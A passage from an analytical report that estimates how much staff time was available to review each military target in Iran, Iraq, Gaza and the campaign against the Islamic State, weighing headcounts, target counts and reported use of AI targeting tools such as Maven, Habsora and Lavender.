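Targets hit later in the campaign are a better test if they were new. CSIS found that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after day 10, and suggests that targets were added more slowly as the original list ran out. If all of these later targets were new, the 800 hours would allow 96 to 160 minutes for each. But CSIS only inferred that the list ran out, and some of the later targets may have been on it since before the war.

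The dynamic targets give a firmer basis. *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready* (Lopez, 2026) reports Caine's statement that the 13,000 included 4,000 targets that appeared once aircraft were already in the air. That is about 105 a day, and staff must have made the final decision on them during the campaign. If 20 of the 100 reviewers handled only these targets, they would have had about 90 minutes of staff time for each. Staff may have prepared folders for some of the 4,000 earlier, because a known target that moves can also count as dynamic.

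### Israel's target bank for Iran

More is public about how Israel prepared its targets. Ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* reports that hundreds of intelligence staff worked in teams on different kinds of target, such as missile stockpiles or senior commanders. A military source told Ynet that the staff had worked in emergency mode since the June 2025 war and that the number of targets had grown by hundreds of percent. An air force official quoted by Israel National News said that most of the targets in the 2026 campaign were new since that war.

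IDF's *What Has Happened Since the Launch of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) reports more than 5,000 new targets and about 500 targets in the opening strike. Suppose that "hundreds" of staff means 300 people working eight hours a day. They would have had 4.8 staff hours for each of the 500 targets on the opening day, and 120 for each of the 5,000 over the roughly 250 days between the two wars. The choice of period alone changes the answer 25-fold. Both figures include time spent finding the targets and collecting intelligence on them, so the time for checking would be a fraction of either.

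It is not certain when the staff found the 5,000 targets. The Israeli military lists them among its figures for the first month of fighting, but also describes them as the result of work since June 2025. If staff had found them all in the first month of fighting, the rate would have been over 160 a day instead of 20. Ynet reported that by 8 March, nine days into the war, Israel had struck only "dozens" of targets not already on its lists, which suggests the longer period is correct.

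New targets and changes of plan still mattered during the war. The air force official said that about 20 percent of sorties changed target in flight. That figure covers switches to other targets in the bank as well as to targets found perhaps an hour earlier.

### Choosing a count

The count has to cover the same forces and the same period of work as the staff hours. Beyond that, the right choice depends on the stage of review:

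- For the analysts who find and vet targets, count every proposal they examined, including the ones they dropped.
- For legal review, count the targets that reached the lawyers, whether or not anyone attacked them.
- For estimates of civilian harm, count aimpoints if staff assess each one separately. Where planners compare several weapons for one aimpoint, count each estimate.
- For the commander's approval, count the targets on the lists put forward for a decision.
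- For the last check before an attack, count strikes, including repeat attacks and any that crews called off.
- For targets from a bank, use the staff hours from the months when people built it, and estimate the final check separately.
- Use munitions only when there is no other count, and expect the resulting time per target to be too short.

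## Counting the reviewers: the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a test

Headcount is usually the least reliable input in the formula. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the highest count of aimpoints is seven times the lowest. But two published staff figures, either of which could be read as the number of people who checked urgent targets, differ by a factor of almost 80.

A published headcount usually covers everyone assigned to a headquarters or cell, including people who are off shift or do not review targets, so counting everyone for a full day overestimates the available review time. But the headcount may also omit analysts in another country or officers in another headquarters who do part of the checking, which causes an underestimate. An outsider rarely knows which error is larger.

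### Twenty soldiers and two thousand

The invasion is also the baseline for a widely repeated claim about how much AI can reduce staffing. In the 18th Airborne Corps' demonstration of Maven, roughly 20 people matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets during the invasion. The 2003 cell, Probasco writes, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

Probasco gives no source for the 2,000 and does not say which measure of performance the corps matched. It could have been targets per day, the time from detection to attack, or something else. The wording is also unclear about whether the 2,000 belonged to the cell or only supported it.

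Later sources state the claim more firmly without new evidence. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, write that 20 people did targeting work in 2022 that had required 2,000 in 2003, citing only the 2024 paper. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, described the 2,000 as intelligence analysts and placed the 20 people in the war in Iran instead of the exercises.

The 2,000 were probably the entire staff of the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia that ran the air campaign. The U.S. Air Force counted 1,966 people there on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. This is an inference from two similar numbers. Probasco does not mention the centre, and 1,966 is slightly below "more than two thousand".

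The cell itself was far smaller. Smith, citing a study by John Fyfe, puts it at 25 people, as does Orban in *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force news story from the war. Different writers call it the dynamic, time-sensitive or time-critical targeting cell.

The corps' cell needed 20 people, a fifth fewer than the 25 in the air operations centre's cell and 99 percent fewer than the 1,966 in the whole centre. For the same number of targets, the staff time available for each would fall by the same proportions. The real reduction probably lies between the two, because the 25 people had a lot of help and the 1,966 did a great deal besides handling urgent targets.

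Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves give a reason to doubt the larger saving. They describe planning air attacks as bigger in scale and significantly more complex than the Army's process for artillery and missiles, which the corps used Maven for. Air planners have to match each target with a weapon, an aircraft and a qualified crew, and then arrange tankers, escorts, radio frequencies and call signs. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose software for this as a future project. If the 2,000 were the staff of the air operations centre, many of them were doing work that the corps' 20 people did not do.

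### Who checked an urgent target

*Command in Air War* (Kometer, 2007) gives the most detailed account of the cell, based on interviews with its members and on a 2004 exercise with a similar cell. The 2003 cell divided Iraq into three sectors and split the work in each between attack coordinators and targeteers. When intelligence pointed to a possible target, the chief entered it in a program that other headquarters could see. Two attack coordinators then searched the day's flights for a nearby aircraft with a suitable weapon. Depending on the case, other members of the team arranged another look at the target, measured its coordinates or estimated the harm to civilians. The team tried to collect all the required approvals before the attack.

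Much of this work was not review. Finding an aircraft, for example, doesn't help establish whether a building is a military objective. Members of the cell also had to divide their attention. In the 2004 exercise each of them had at least four to six chat rooms open, and the chief, who had been a deputy chief of the cell in 2003, routinely watched ten or more. Orban adds that the 2003 cell tracked friendly forces to help prevent attacks on them.

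However, people outside the cell did some of the checking. Orban says the cell worked with other planners in the centre before any attack was approved, and Smith notes that targeteers sat in sections throughout the building.

The largest outside group worked at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia. Kometer reports that 1,500 support staff there handled reconnaissance from U-2 aircraft and Predator drones. They served the whole campaign, so they should not all be counted as reviewers for the cell. But if only one in 50 was studying images for the cell at any given time, that would add 30 people, more than the cell itself had.

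Dividing a cell's staff hours by its number of targets can leave out even the lawyer's work. In the early part of the war in Afghanistan, Kometer writes, the equivalent cell had five members: a chief, two targeteers, a liaison officer for the Predators and a manager for the other sensors. The military lawyer sat elsewhere in the building, and the specialists who measured coordinates were in a different building. Members of the cell walked around to collect signatures.

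A headcount of the corps' cell of 20 also leaves out the developers and technicians whose software did some of the searching that staff did by hand in 2003. At least 21 companies worked on Maven, and their developers and technicians took part in the exercises. When bad weather made an algorithm less accurate, soldiers consulted the developers, who improved it. Intelligence analysts review the images that Maven highlights, but Probasco does not say whether those analysts were among the 20.

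### Four answers from one war

Smith, citing the historian Benjamin Lambeth, reports that the cell developed over 3,000 targets in the three weeks of major combat and assigned over 2,000 of them for attack. The U.S. Air Force instead counted missions by aircraft and missiles, with 156 against time-sensitive targets and 686 against dynamic ones over 30 days, or 842 in all.

Suppose everyone worked 12 hours a day, every day, and did nothing but review targets. The 25 members of the cell would have worked 25 × 12 × 21 = 6,300 hours in three weeks, or 2.1 hours for each of 3,000 targets. Changing the headcount or the number of targets gives three more estimates.

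| Staff counted | Hours per target developed (3,000 in 21 days) | Hours per mission (842 in 30 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 in the cell | 2.1 | 11 |
| 1,966 in the whole centre | 165 | 840 |

The largest estimate of review time is 400 times the smallest. The choice of headcount accounts for a factor of 79. The choice between counting targets and counting missions, which cover different periods, accounts for a factor of five.

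Neither answer in the bottom row is a credible review time, because each divides the hours of a whole headquarters by the output of one small part of it. Stutz (2003), in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*, reports that aircraft flew between 1,500 and almost 2,000 sorties a day in the first two weeks, which the centre's staff had to plan and direct. The staff also managed about 1,200 airspace control measures a day, such as reserved corridors and restricted areas.

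The whole staff is better compared with everything the centre handled. In 30 days, 1,966 people would have worked about 708,000 hours, or 23 hours for each of the 30,542 aimpoints that American and allied forces proposed, but most of those hours would have gone to other work. If a tenth of the staff reviewed targets for half of each shift, each aimpoint could have received about 70 minutes. Both shares are invented, and the true ones could be much higher or lower.

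The 23-hour figure also leaves out a lot of work by other people. The air headquarters proposed only 6,918 aimpoints, less than a quarter of the total. Ground forces proposed 17,613, and special operations forces proposed most of the rest. Staff in those forces had presumably examined the targets before sending them to the centre, and not all of those staff are counted among the 1,966 people.

The formula also treats every hour of the centre's staff time as equally valuable, although some staff were specialists and others were learning on the job. The Air Force notes that only about 43 percent of them had formal training in how such a centre works.

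The 2.1-hour estimate is the most useful of the four, since the staff and the targets both belong to the cell. It could still be too low or too high. Neither Smith nor Orban says whether the 25 people were the whole team or the number on duty at one time. A sergeant on the team told Stutz that the team supplied estimates of civilian harm around the clock, so if 25 was the total, only 12 or 13 were working at any moment. If 25 people were on duty day and night, the estimate doubles to 4.2 hours. If the whole team was 25 and its members spent a third of their time checking targets, the estimate drops to 42 minutes.

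### Why 3,000 targets became 842 missions

The two counts differ partly because they describe different stages. The 3,000 are targets the cell developed, about a third of which were never assigned. The 842 are missions that forces carried out, and one mission can hit several targets. An average of 2.4 targets per mission would account for all 2,000 assigned targets, but the Air Force doesn't give an average, so this is only a possibility. The Air Force count also covers nine more days, which makes the gap harder to explain because those days should have added missions, though the heaviest fighting was over by then.

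The counts probably also differ because the sources define their targets differently. The Air Force reserved the label "time-sensitive" for Iraqi leaders, weapons of mass destruction and terrorists. It called highly mobile or otherwise important targets "dynamic" and attacked them by diverting aircraft already in the air. According to Orban, the cell also arranged urgent air support for special operations teams, sometimes within two or three minutes. Lambeth's total may include such cases, and the Air Force's may not. Kometer reports over 50 "rapid-reaction raids", which could be mainly the 50 missions that the Air Force recorded against leaders. For 50 raids, the cell's 6,300 hours would come to 126 hours per raid.

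The 3,000 developed targets are the best choice for estimating review time. If the cell dropped 1,000 of them almost immediately, the other 2,000 could have received just over three hours each.

### One-tenth of the manpower

Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led the development of Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps, has given a different ratio. According to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*, he said on a podcast that a classified study had tested the system on an operation the size of the Iraq war and found that staff could plan it with one-tenth of the manpower. He thought the figure would have improved since.

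One-tenth of 1,966 is about 200 people, ten times the size of the corps' cell. Both claims could be true, since planning a whole operation takes far more people than handling its urgent targets. But The Economist gives neither the study's starting headcount nor the jobs it covered, and the study is classified, so outsiders cannot check it. For a whole headquarters, a saving of 90 percent seems more believable than 99 percent, because it at least comes from a study of planning a whole operation.

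CSIS describes the gain as a tenfold rise in the number of targets that American forces could strike in a day. With the same staff, that rise in output would also leave one-tenth of the time for each target. Applying both ratios would reduce the time to one-hundredth, which would be a mistake if O'Callaghan and CSIS are describing the same gain in different ways, as they may well be.

Other accounts of the savings mix staff time with elapsed time. A former NATO general told The Economist that work that used to take dozens of people tens of hours could now take two minutes. If "dozens" means 40 people and "tens" means 20 hours, the old process took up to 800 staff hours. The general didn't say how many people work during the two minutes, so there is no comparable figure for the new process.

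### Choosing a headcount

An accurate count of legal staff can still be a poor guide to the time available for a particular check. The Air Force had 80 legal staff among the nearly 55,000 people it sent to the war. If all 80 had spent 12 hours a day reviewing the proposed aimpoints, they would have had 57 minutes for each. Many of them must have had other legal work, and if only five had reviewed targets, they would have had three and a half minutes for each.

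Cuts can also fall on a single speciality. An official told The Economist in 2026 that the CENTCOM team working on civilian harm had shrunk to a third of its earlier size. A headquarters could replace such staff with the same number of flight planners and report an unchanged headcount.

The following rules avoid most of these problems:

1. Decide which targets to count first, and then count the people who worked on them. For the urgent targets of 2003, start from the 25 people in the cell.
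2. Find out whether the number means everyone on the team or the people on duty at one time. If no source says, work the sum both ways.
3. Take the headcount from the period when the work was done. The centre in Saudi Arabia almost tripled its staff for the war, so the peacetime figure would make the review time far too short.
4. Keep analysts, lawyers and specialists in civilian harm separate wherever the sources allow it.
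5. Subtract time for other duties. Where nobody has published the share, try a low and a high one and give both answers.
6. Add outside support only with some evidence of how many people worked on these targets and for how long. Without it, state that the answer leaves their time out.
7. If the only headcount is for a whole headquarters, divide it by everything the headquarters handled. Treat the result as a ceiling on the time its own staff could have spent.
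8. When comparing headcounts before and after new software, include supporting jobs such as tanker scheduling in both or in neither.

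## Gaza: analysts, lawyers and targets from 2021 to 2025

Israel's war in Gaza began after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli military has published running totals of the targets it struck, and newspapers have reported rough numbers for the analysts who find targets and the lawyers who advise on them. Intelligence officers have told journalists how long they spent on a target. Outsiders can therefore compare the time available to review each target with the time officers say they spent, which they cannot do for Iraq in 2003.

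### The targets directorate and its software

Israel's Military Intelligence set up a targets directorate in 2019. In earlier conflicts, the air force had hit every target it knew of within a few weeks, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. The directorate was meant to prevent this by building up a bank of targets in advance. The Jerusalem Post visited the unit in 2023 and reported 200 trained targeting soldiers at one site, with an average age of 24 or 25. Before 2019, these staff had worked in many places, and some targets reached the air force by telephone and were written down by hand.

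Two of the analysts' programs have become widely known. According to press reports summarised by Sylvia (2025), Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", helps find fixed targets such as buildings, while Lavender helps build profiles of individuals. An IDF (2024) article, last updated in October 2026, describes Habsora as a tool that combines data from separate databases and suggests physical objects for an analyst to investigate.

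The military first used Habsora in an operation in May 2021, during an 11-day war in Gaza. Israel struck about 1,500 targets in that war, and about 200 of them came from Habsora, according to *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023), a report for the American broadcaster NPR. Staff must have found the other 87 percent without it.

Lavender became public in April 2024, when Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The investigation drew on six unnamed intelligence officers. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a podcast from December 2025, Abraham said that the program rated more than two million people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic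 Jihad, and that the army then set a threshold and treated everyone above it as a member. The army rejects this account and says that Lavender is a database, not a list of people to attack.

Software also helps with later steps. NZ Herald reports that one tool uses drone images and phone signals to estimate how many civilians are near a target. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* (November 2023) reports that early in the war the directorate's technologists built Benji, an app that assigns bombs, missiles or shells to targets.

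### How many new targets a day

Published rates for the directorate range from about ten new targets a day to 150 or more. Much of the difference arises because some rates are from peacetime and others are from the busiest days of a war.

The best-known numbers come from Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until early 2023. In a 2023 interview, Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, he said that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in May 2021 the directorate produced 100 a day and Israeli forces attacked half of them. Common Dreams reported that a source in a +972 investigation later gave the same two rates, but the source may only have been repeating Kochavi's public statements.

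An increase from 50 targets a year to 100 a day is 730-fold. Kochavi described a much smaller increase in a November 2022 speech, reported in JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did’*. He said the number of targets that used to take a year now took a month or two, depending on the region, which is a six- to twelvefold increase. The Jerusalem Post reported a similar increase after its visit: the staff found and approved ten targets in ten days before 2019, and about 100 in ten days by 2023. A tenfold increase, to about ten targets a day, is therefore more plausible for ordinary times.

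Even for May 2021, it is unclear how long the directorate produced 100 targets a day. Over all 11 days, that rate would have produced 1,100 targets, and Israel would have attacked about 550 of them, well above the 200 that came from Habsora. The directorate may have found the rest without Habsora, or it may have reached 100 a day only towards the end. Kochavi said the rate applied once "this machine" was activated, but did not say when that was.

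Ynetnews reported an average of some 150 new targets a day in the war that began in October 2023. At about the same time, in early November, The Times of Israel reported an army statement that the directorate had identified some 1,200 new targets since the ground offensive began the week before. That is about 170 a day over seven days, which fits the Ynetnews average.

Ynetnews also gave two figures that are inconsistent with the reported daily average. It wrote that the directorate had started the war with several thousand targets and had since tripled its list, and it gave a total of 12,000 targets, described as identified in the headline but as struck in the article. If the list had grown from 4,000 to 12,000 in the first 26 days, the directorate would have added about 310 targets a day, twice the reported average.

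The official count is far lower. According to the IDF's *Operational Targets* (2024), a page of running totals, the directorate's target centre had marked just over 3,600 targets during the war by 2 April 2024, or about 20 a day over 178 days. At 150 a day, the centre would have reached 3,600 in 24 days, around the end of October 2023. The page may have shown an outdated number, or the centre may have counted only some kinds of target.

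### Staff hours for the analysts

No exact wartime headcount for the directorate is public. Kochavi spoke of "hundreds of officers and soldiers", and the army said in November 2023 that hundreds of soldiers were working on new targets. "Hundreds" could mean anything from 200, the number in The Jerusalem Post, to about 900. If each person worked 12 hours a day and the directorate produced 150 targets a day, the staff time per target was between 16 hours (200 × 12 ÷ 150) and 72 hours (900 × 12 ÷ 150). The table repeats this calculation for the other wartime rates.

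| New targets a day | Where the rate comes from | Hours per target, 200 staff | Hours per target, 900 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Official count to April 2024 | 120 | 540 |
| 150 | Ynetnews' reported average | 16 | 72 |
| 170 | 1,200 targets in a week | 14 | 64 |
| 310 | A list that tripled to 12,000 | 8 | 35 |

As with Israel's target bank for Iran, only a fraction of these hours went into checking. Some of the staff also worked on Lebanon and other fronts. If half of the 200 worked on Gaza and spent a fifth of their time checking, the 16 hours would fall to 1.6. But 200 was the number of staff before the war, and reservists may have joined them.

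The army used to spend far more staff time on each target. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer and former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told Brumfiel that a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. That is close to Kochavi's figure of 50 a year, though Mimran was giving a rough impression. If the officers worked 12-hour days, they would have spent 72,000 hours in total, or 720 to 1,440 per target. Eight-hour days, which are more likely in peacetime, would give 480 to 960 hours per target.

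Mimran thought that Habsora and related systems could suggest around 200 targets in 10 to 12 days. Brumfiel calls this at least 50 times faster, and Mimran's figures work out to 50 to 120 times. But this compares finished targets with suggestions, some of which analysts would presumably drop. It also compares only pace, because Mimran gave no headcount for the newer system. If the same 20 officers handled the 200 suggestions on 12-hour days, they would have had 12 to 14 hours for each, slightly less than the 16 hours that 200 staff would have had at 150 targets a day.

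Although the hours fell 45-fold, from 720 to 16, the amount of checking analysts did may have fallen by less. The Jerusalem Post reports that connecting the evidence against a new target used to take 24 hours and now takes three minutes, because the software lays out the relevant data for the analyst. At that rate, one person could do this step for 150 targets in seven and a half hours. Most of the time saved had probably been spent searching, though some of that searching may have doubled as checking.

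### Staff hours for the lawyers

Lawyers had much less time per target than analysts because there were fewer of them and they had to deal with old targets as well as new ones. The Jerusalem Post reports that, over the whole war, as many as three dozen full-time lawyers from the military's International Law Department and about 100 reservists advised commanders. By 1 November 2023, Israel had announced striking 11,000 targets in Gaza, according to Airwars. If all 136 lawyers worked 12 hours a day for 25 days, they had 40,800 hours, or about 3.7 hours per target.

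Airwars counts 23 days up to 1 November, which gives 478 targets a day. Counting from 7 October gives 25 days, or 440 targets a day. Using 23 days would lower the estimated lawyers' time to 3.4 hours per target, a small change compared with the uncertainty about how many lawyers worked on targets.

The 3.7 hours is a maximum for the average wartime legal review of a struck target, because it assumes that the lawyers did nothing else. They were spread between the high command, regional headquarters and division headquarters near the front, and Israel was fighting on several fronts. A lawyer posted to a division in the north would have seen few of the air force's targets in Gaza. The Jerusalem Post also lists a great deal of other work:

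- rules of engagement for as many as 50,000 infantry soldiers and tank crews in Gaza
- evacuations of more than a million civilians at a time
- instructions for fighting in thousands of tunnels
- mass arrests and detention
- Israel's obligations on humanitarian aid, and dealings with international organisations
- soldiers who risked arrest abroad, a subject with its own permanent team of lawyers

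Some of this work came after the first 25 days, since the ground offensive began only on 27 October and soldiers travelled abroad later. But Israel was already urging civilians to leave northern Gaza in October, and preparing an invasion also takes legal work.

In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott takes a more pessimistic view of the same weeks. He starts from the air force's announcement of 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He cites Mimran's estimate that at most about 50 lawyers served Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Gaza. Allowing for shifts, other duties and lawyers who had not yet arrived, Elliott guesses that ten were reviewing targets at any one time, and he considers diligent review at that pace implausible. Ten lawyers handling 36 targets an hour would have just under 17 minutes for each.

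That is about one-thirteenth of 3.7 hours. Most of the gap comes from the number of lawyers on duty, which is ten in Elliott's version and 68 if half of the 136 were always working. The rest comes from the pace of 36 an hour, which is twice the average up to 1 November. Elliott's ten is a guess, and one of his reasons for it now looks weaker because, according to The Jerusalem Post, the department's lawyers were essentially in position by 11:30 a.m. on 7 October. The newspaper doesn't report how many had arrived by then, and the reservists may have taken longer.

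Both sums assume that a lawyer reviews every target. According to RUSI's commentary, Israeli military lawyers must sign off on every target, even when there are hundreds in a day, and Articles of War describes a similar rule for planned targets. But Cox, a former American military lawyer, replied to Elliott that armies do not require a lawyer to read every file, and that this isn't always possible in large-scale combat. Cox was describing military practice in general and has no connection with the Israeli army. If Israeli lawyers reviewed only half of the 11,000 targets, they could have spent up to 7.4 hours on each of those.

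### Targets approved before the war

Many of the targets struck in the first days must have come from the target bank. At 150 a day, the directorate would have added about 625 targets in the first 100 hours, when the air force struck 3,600. Unless other units supplied the remaining 3,000 or so, they were already on file. Most of the review of those targets took place in peacetime, and wartime staff had to check that the files were still correct.

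The Jerusalem Post describes this last check. Shortly before an attack, staff make sure that the military object is still there and that no civilians have moved into the line of fire, rather than relying on an old entry. The newspaper heard this from the unit during an arranged visit a few months before the war, so its account is evidence of the procedure, not of how carefully staff followed it in October.

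Lawyers would have had more time for each new target if they had already approved others before the war. Suppose they had approved 4,000 of the 11,000 targets by then and took 15 minutes to recheck each. The rechecks would use 1,000 of their 40,800 hours and leave 5.7 hours for each of the other 7,000. The figure would be lower if they also spent time in those weeks reviewing targets that Israel did not strike.

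A bank of 4,000 targets plus 150 new ones a day for 25 days comes to 7,750, which is 3,250 fewer than Israel reported striking. Other units may have found some of the missing targets, the directorate may have worked faster than its reported average, or the military may have counted some sites twice.

### The pace after the first weeks

The number of targets struck per day fell sharply after October 2023. In the table below, the figure for 14 December comes from Brumfiel and the one for April 2024 from the army's page of totals. A later version of that page gives about 40,300 targets struck from the air by 25 September 2024. The total for 2025, about 19,530 up to 15 December, comes from an army summary published by Israel National News. The last two columns show the most time lawyers could have had for each target if they worked 12 hours a day and had no other duties.

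| Period | Targets struck in Gaza | Per day | Hours per target, 136 lawyers | Hours per target, 36 lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October to 1 November 2023 | 11,000 | 440 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 1 November to 14 December 2023 | 11,000 | 256 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| 14 December 2023 to 2 April 2024 | 10,000 | 91 | 18 | 4.8 |
| 2 April to 25 September 2024 | 8,300 | 47 | 35 | 9.2 |
| 1 January to 15 December 2025 | 19,530 | 56 | 29 | 7.7 |

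The column for 36 lawyers shows the result if all the reservists had gone home. Even then, the full-time lawyers could have had more time per target in 2024 and 2025 than the whole group had in October 2023. The periods are not perfectly comparable because the two 2024 totals cover only air attacks, while the others may include artillery or naval fire.

Some weeks were also busier than the yearly average. During the advance on Gaza City in September 2025, the air force was making more than 100 strikes a day and hit over 140 targets in one 24-hour period, according to JNS.

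Breaking Defense (2024) noted that the military did not define "target" when it published air force figures in February 2024. Those figures, reported in Ynetnews' *Over 31,000 bombs, and 186,000 flight hours*, include about 33,600 attacks by jets, helicopters and drones on 31,000 targets, 29,000 of them in Gaza. That is 1.1 attacks per target, compared with 2.7 in Israel's 2026 campaign against Iran. The military may have counted a single building as a target in Gaza but a whole base as one in Iran, or it may have counted a second attack on the same site as a new target. Either would make the review time per site look shorter than it was.

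About 7,000 of the attacks up to February 2024 were immediate responses to requests from ground forces. People at the front would have done much of the checking for these, as with close air support in Iraq in 2003. If all 7,000 were in Gaza and counted as one target each, excluding them would raise the estimate of headquarters' time for each of the other 22,000 by about a third. The adjustment would be small for the first 25 days, because few troops were inside Gaza before 27 October.

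Such requests remained common. The Jerusalem Post reports that by 2026 the air force had carried out 23,860 attacks at the request of ground forces in Gaza and Lebanon, often within seconds or minutes instead of the hours it once needed. The same announcement said that 135,000 bombs had been dropped on all fronts since October 2023, but this figure doesn't help with an estimate for Gaza because it comes without a count of targets or a breakdown by front.

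### Twenty seconds per person

The best-known statement about actual review time in Gaza comes from Abraham's article, in which one intelligence officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. His figure excludes the time others spent locating the person or estimating the harm to civilians. Fortune (2024) noted that the sources are unnamed and that it could not verify their claims.

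The formula can be run backwards to estimate how much work such checks involve. At 20 seconds each, checking all 37,000 people would take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 staff hours. The directorate's 200 soldiers could have done this in just over an hour. The actual staff time may have been lower, because the army did not attack everyone Lavender marked in those weeks. By 1 November it had struck only 11,000 targets of all kinds.

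The officer's daily workload gives the same impression. Common Dreams reported that the officer, whom +972 calls B., spoke of checking "dozens" of people a day. Even 89 checks of 20 seconds each would take less than half an hour. At that rate, B. would have had to check 2,160 people to fill a 12-hour day. With 60 people to check in those 12 hours and no other duties, B. could have spent 12 minutes on each.

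So the workload B. described does not by itself explain such short checks. B. may have had other work, but it would have had to take up more than 11 hours of the day to cut the time for each person from 12 minutes to 20 seconds.

According to Fortune's summary of the testimony, officers spent only seconds on each person because the list was so long and most of the people on it were of such low importance. The list was too long to research in the old way. At the 720 hours per target implied by Mimran's account, 200 people would have needed about 30 years to research 37,000 names. If they had done nothing else, they could have spent an hour on each name in just over 15 days, or five minutes on each in less than a day and a half.

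The army's rule for approving targets explains the 20-second reviews better than workload does. Abraham reports that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the program had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. If the army required officers only to confirm that the target was male, 20 seconds would have been enough even when they had few targets to review.

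The later strike totals give this some support. In the podcast, Abraham said that for "many, many months" officers had to make only this check and the estimate of civilian harm. By the winter, Israel was striking about a fifth as many targets a day as in October. If a heavy workload had been the main reason for the short checks, officers should have had time for longer ones by then. The evidence is weak because the army may also have reduced the number of reviewers, and nobody has published how many of the later targets came from Lavender.

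### The army's account

The Israeli military denies that its analysts worked in this way. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition. The military also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

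The IDF's longer article describes the stages that follow. A trained analyst identifies the target, and an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it. Specialists from other professions then give their views, including on legal and humanitarian questions. An operational commander, not the people who identified the target, decides whether to strike. For each strike, staff must also assess the expected military advantage and harm to civilians. Elliott writes that Mimran and a co-author, Gal Dahan, similarly describe the software as a preliminary step, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers consider its suggestions in a "target room".

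If the army followed these procedures, each target received much more than 20 seconds of staff time in total. But the article and the statement describe what the rules require, and neither gives a number of reviewers or a time per target. Elliott notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20 seconds. His explanation is that the army accurately described the process as designed, while the officers described how people used the tools under the pressure of the first weeks.

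Noah Sylvia's writing shifted in a similar direction. In the RUSI commentary, from the early months of the war, he expected commanders to want several people to cross-check each of Habsora's suggestions, which would occupy many of the directorate's analysts. Nearly nine months into the war, in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, he judged that the army had used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy.

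The testimony and the army's account may also describe different parts of the same review. An officer could spend 20 seconds checking a person's identity while other staff spent an hour on the building, the weapon and the number of civilians nearby. The target would then have received over an hour of staff time, but only 20 seconds of it would have gone into checking who he was, unless someone later rechecked the intelligence on him.

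## Iraq and Syria from 2014: the campaign against the Islamic State and after

In August 2014 American aircraft began bombing the Islamic State, an armed group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. A large American-led coalition came to carry out the campaign, called Operation Inherent Resolve. The coalition hit far fewer targets a day than Israel did in Gaza in October 2023, but its campaign lasted for years. The coalition published running totals and a definition of a strike, but much less is public about the people who checked its targets.

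### Three totals that seem to disagree

Airwars gives just over 3,000 targets for the first six months of the campaign, or about 17 a day. Iraqi News' *US-led coalition conducts 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria in 2 years* cites a Pentagon report of 26,374 targets and 14,093 strikes up to July 2016, or about 37 targets a day. In New Lines' *US-Israeli Attacks on Iran Show a Pattern of ‘Double-Tap’ Strikes*, Airwars director Emily Tripp puts the most intense period of fighting at about 800 targets a month, or 26 a day. Her figure seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's, since the pace at the height of the war can hardly have been lower than the average for its first two years.

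The six-month figure is off by a month. Christian Today's *US airstrikes have devastated targets in Iraq and Syria* reports that the Pentagon had counted 3,222 targets by 7 January 2015, five months into the campaign, or 21 a day. *Central Command Updates Iraq-Syria Target Counts* (Pellerin, 2015), a report by the Pentagon's news service, puts the official total at 5,314 by 17 March. The coalition therefore hit about 30 targets a day between those dates, and at that rate would have reached roughly 4,200 by the six-month mark in February. This weakens Airwars's comparison with Iran, because the roughly 4,000 targets that the United States and Israel hit there in four days were about as many as the coalition hit in six months, not clearly more.

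The table gives the pace between successive official totals. The last row uses the coalition's count of 24,566 strikes by 9 August 2017.

| Period | Targets a day | Strikes a day | Targets per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2014 to 7 January 2015 | 21 | 11 | 1.9 |
| 7 January to 17 March 2015 | 30 | 18 | 1.7 |
| 17 March 2015 to 27 July 2016 | 42 | 22 | 1.9 |
| 27 July 2016 to 9 August 2017 | – | 28 | – |

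The last row probably explains the figure of 800 a month. Twenty-eight strikes a day is about 840 a month. The period includes most of the battle for Mosul and the start of the battle for Raqqa, the heaviest fighting of the war. Tripp was speaking in an interview and may have said "targets" when the count was of strikes. At 1.9 targets per strike, 800 strikes would mean about 1,500 targets a month, or 50 a day.

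The real peak may have been higher. The coalition's total had passed 32,000 targets by 30 September 2016, which implies about 87 a day over the previous nine weeks. Either the pace doubled that summer or the coalition was adding targets to its total that it had hit earlier but not yet counted.

Munitions counts can't settle this, because the number of munitions per strike changed. It was 2.8 in the first five months. Defense One's *How Many Airstrikes Did US Forces Execute in 2016?* (2017) gives 30,743 bombs and 7,473 strikes for 2016, or 4.1 per strike. It also estimates that the Americans dropped 24,287 of those bombs, assuming that their share of the bombs was the same as their share of the strikes, 79 percent.

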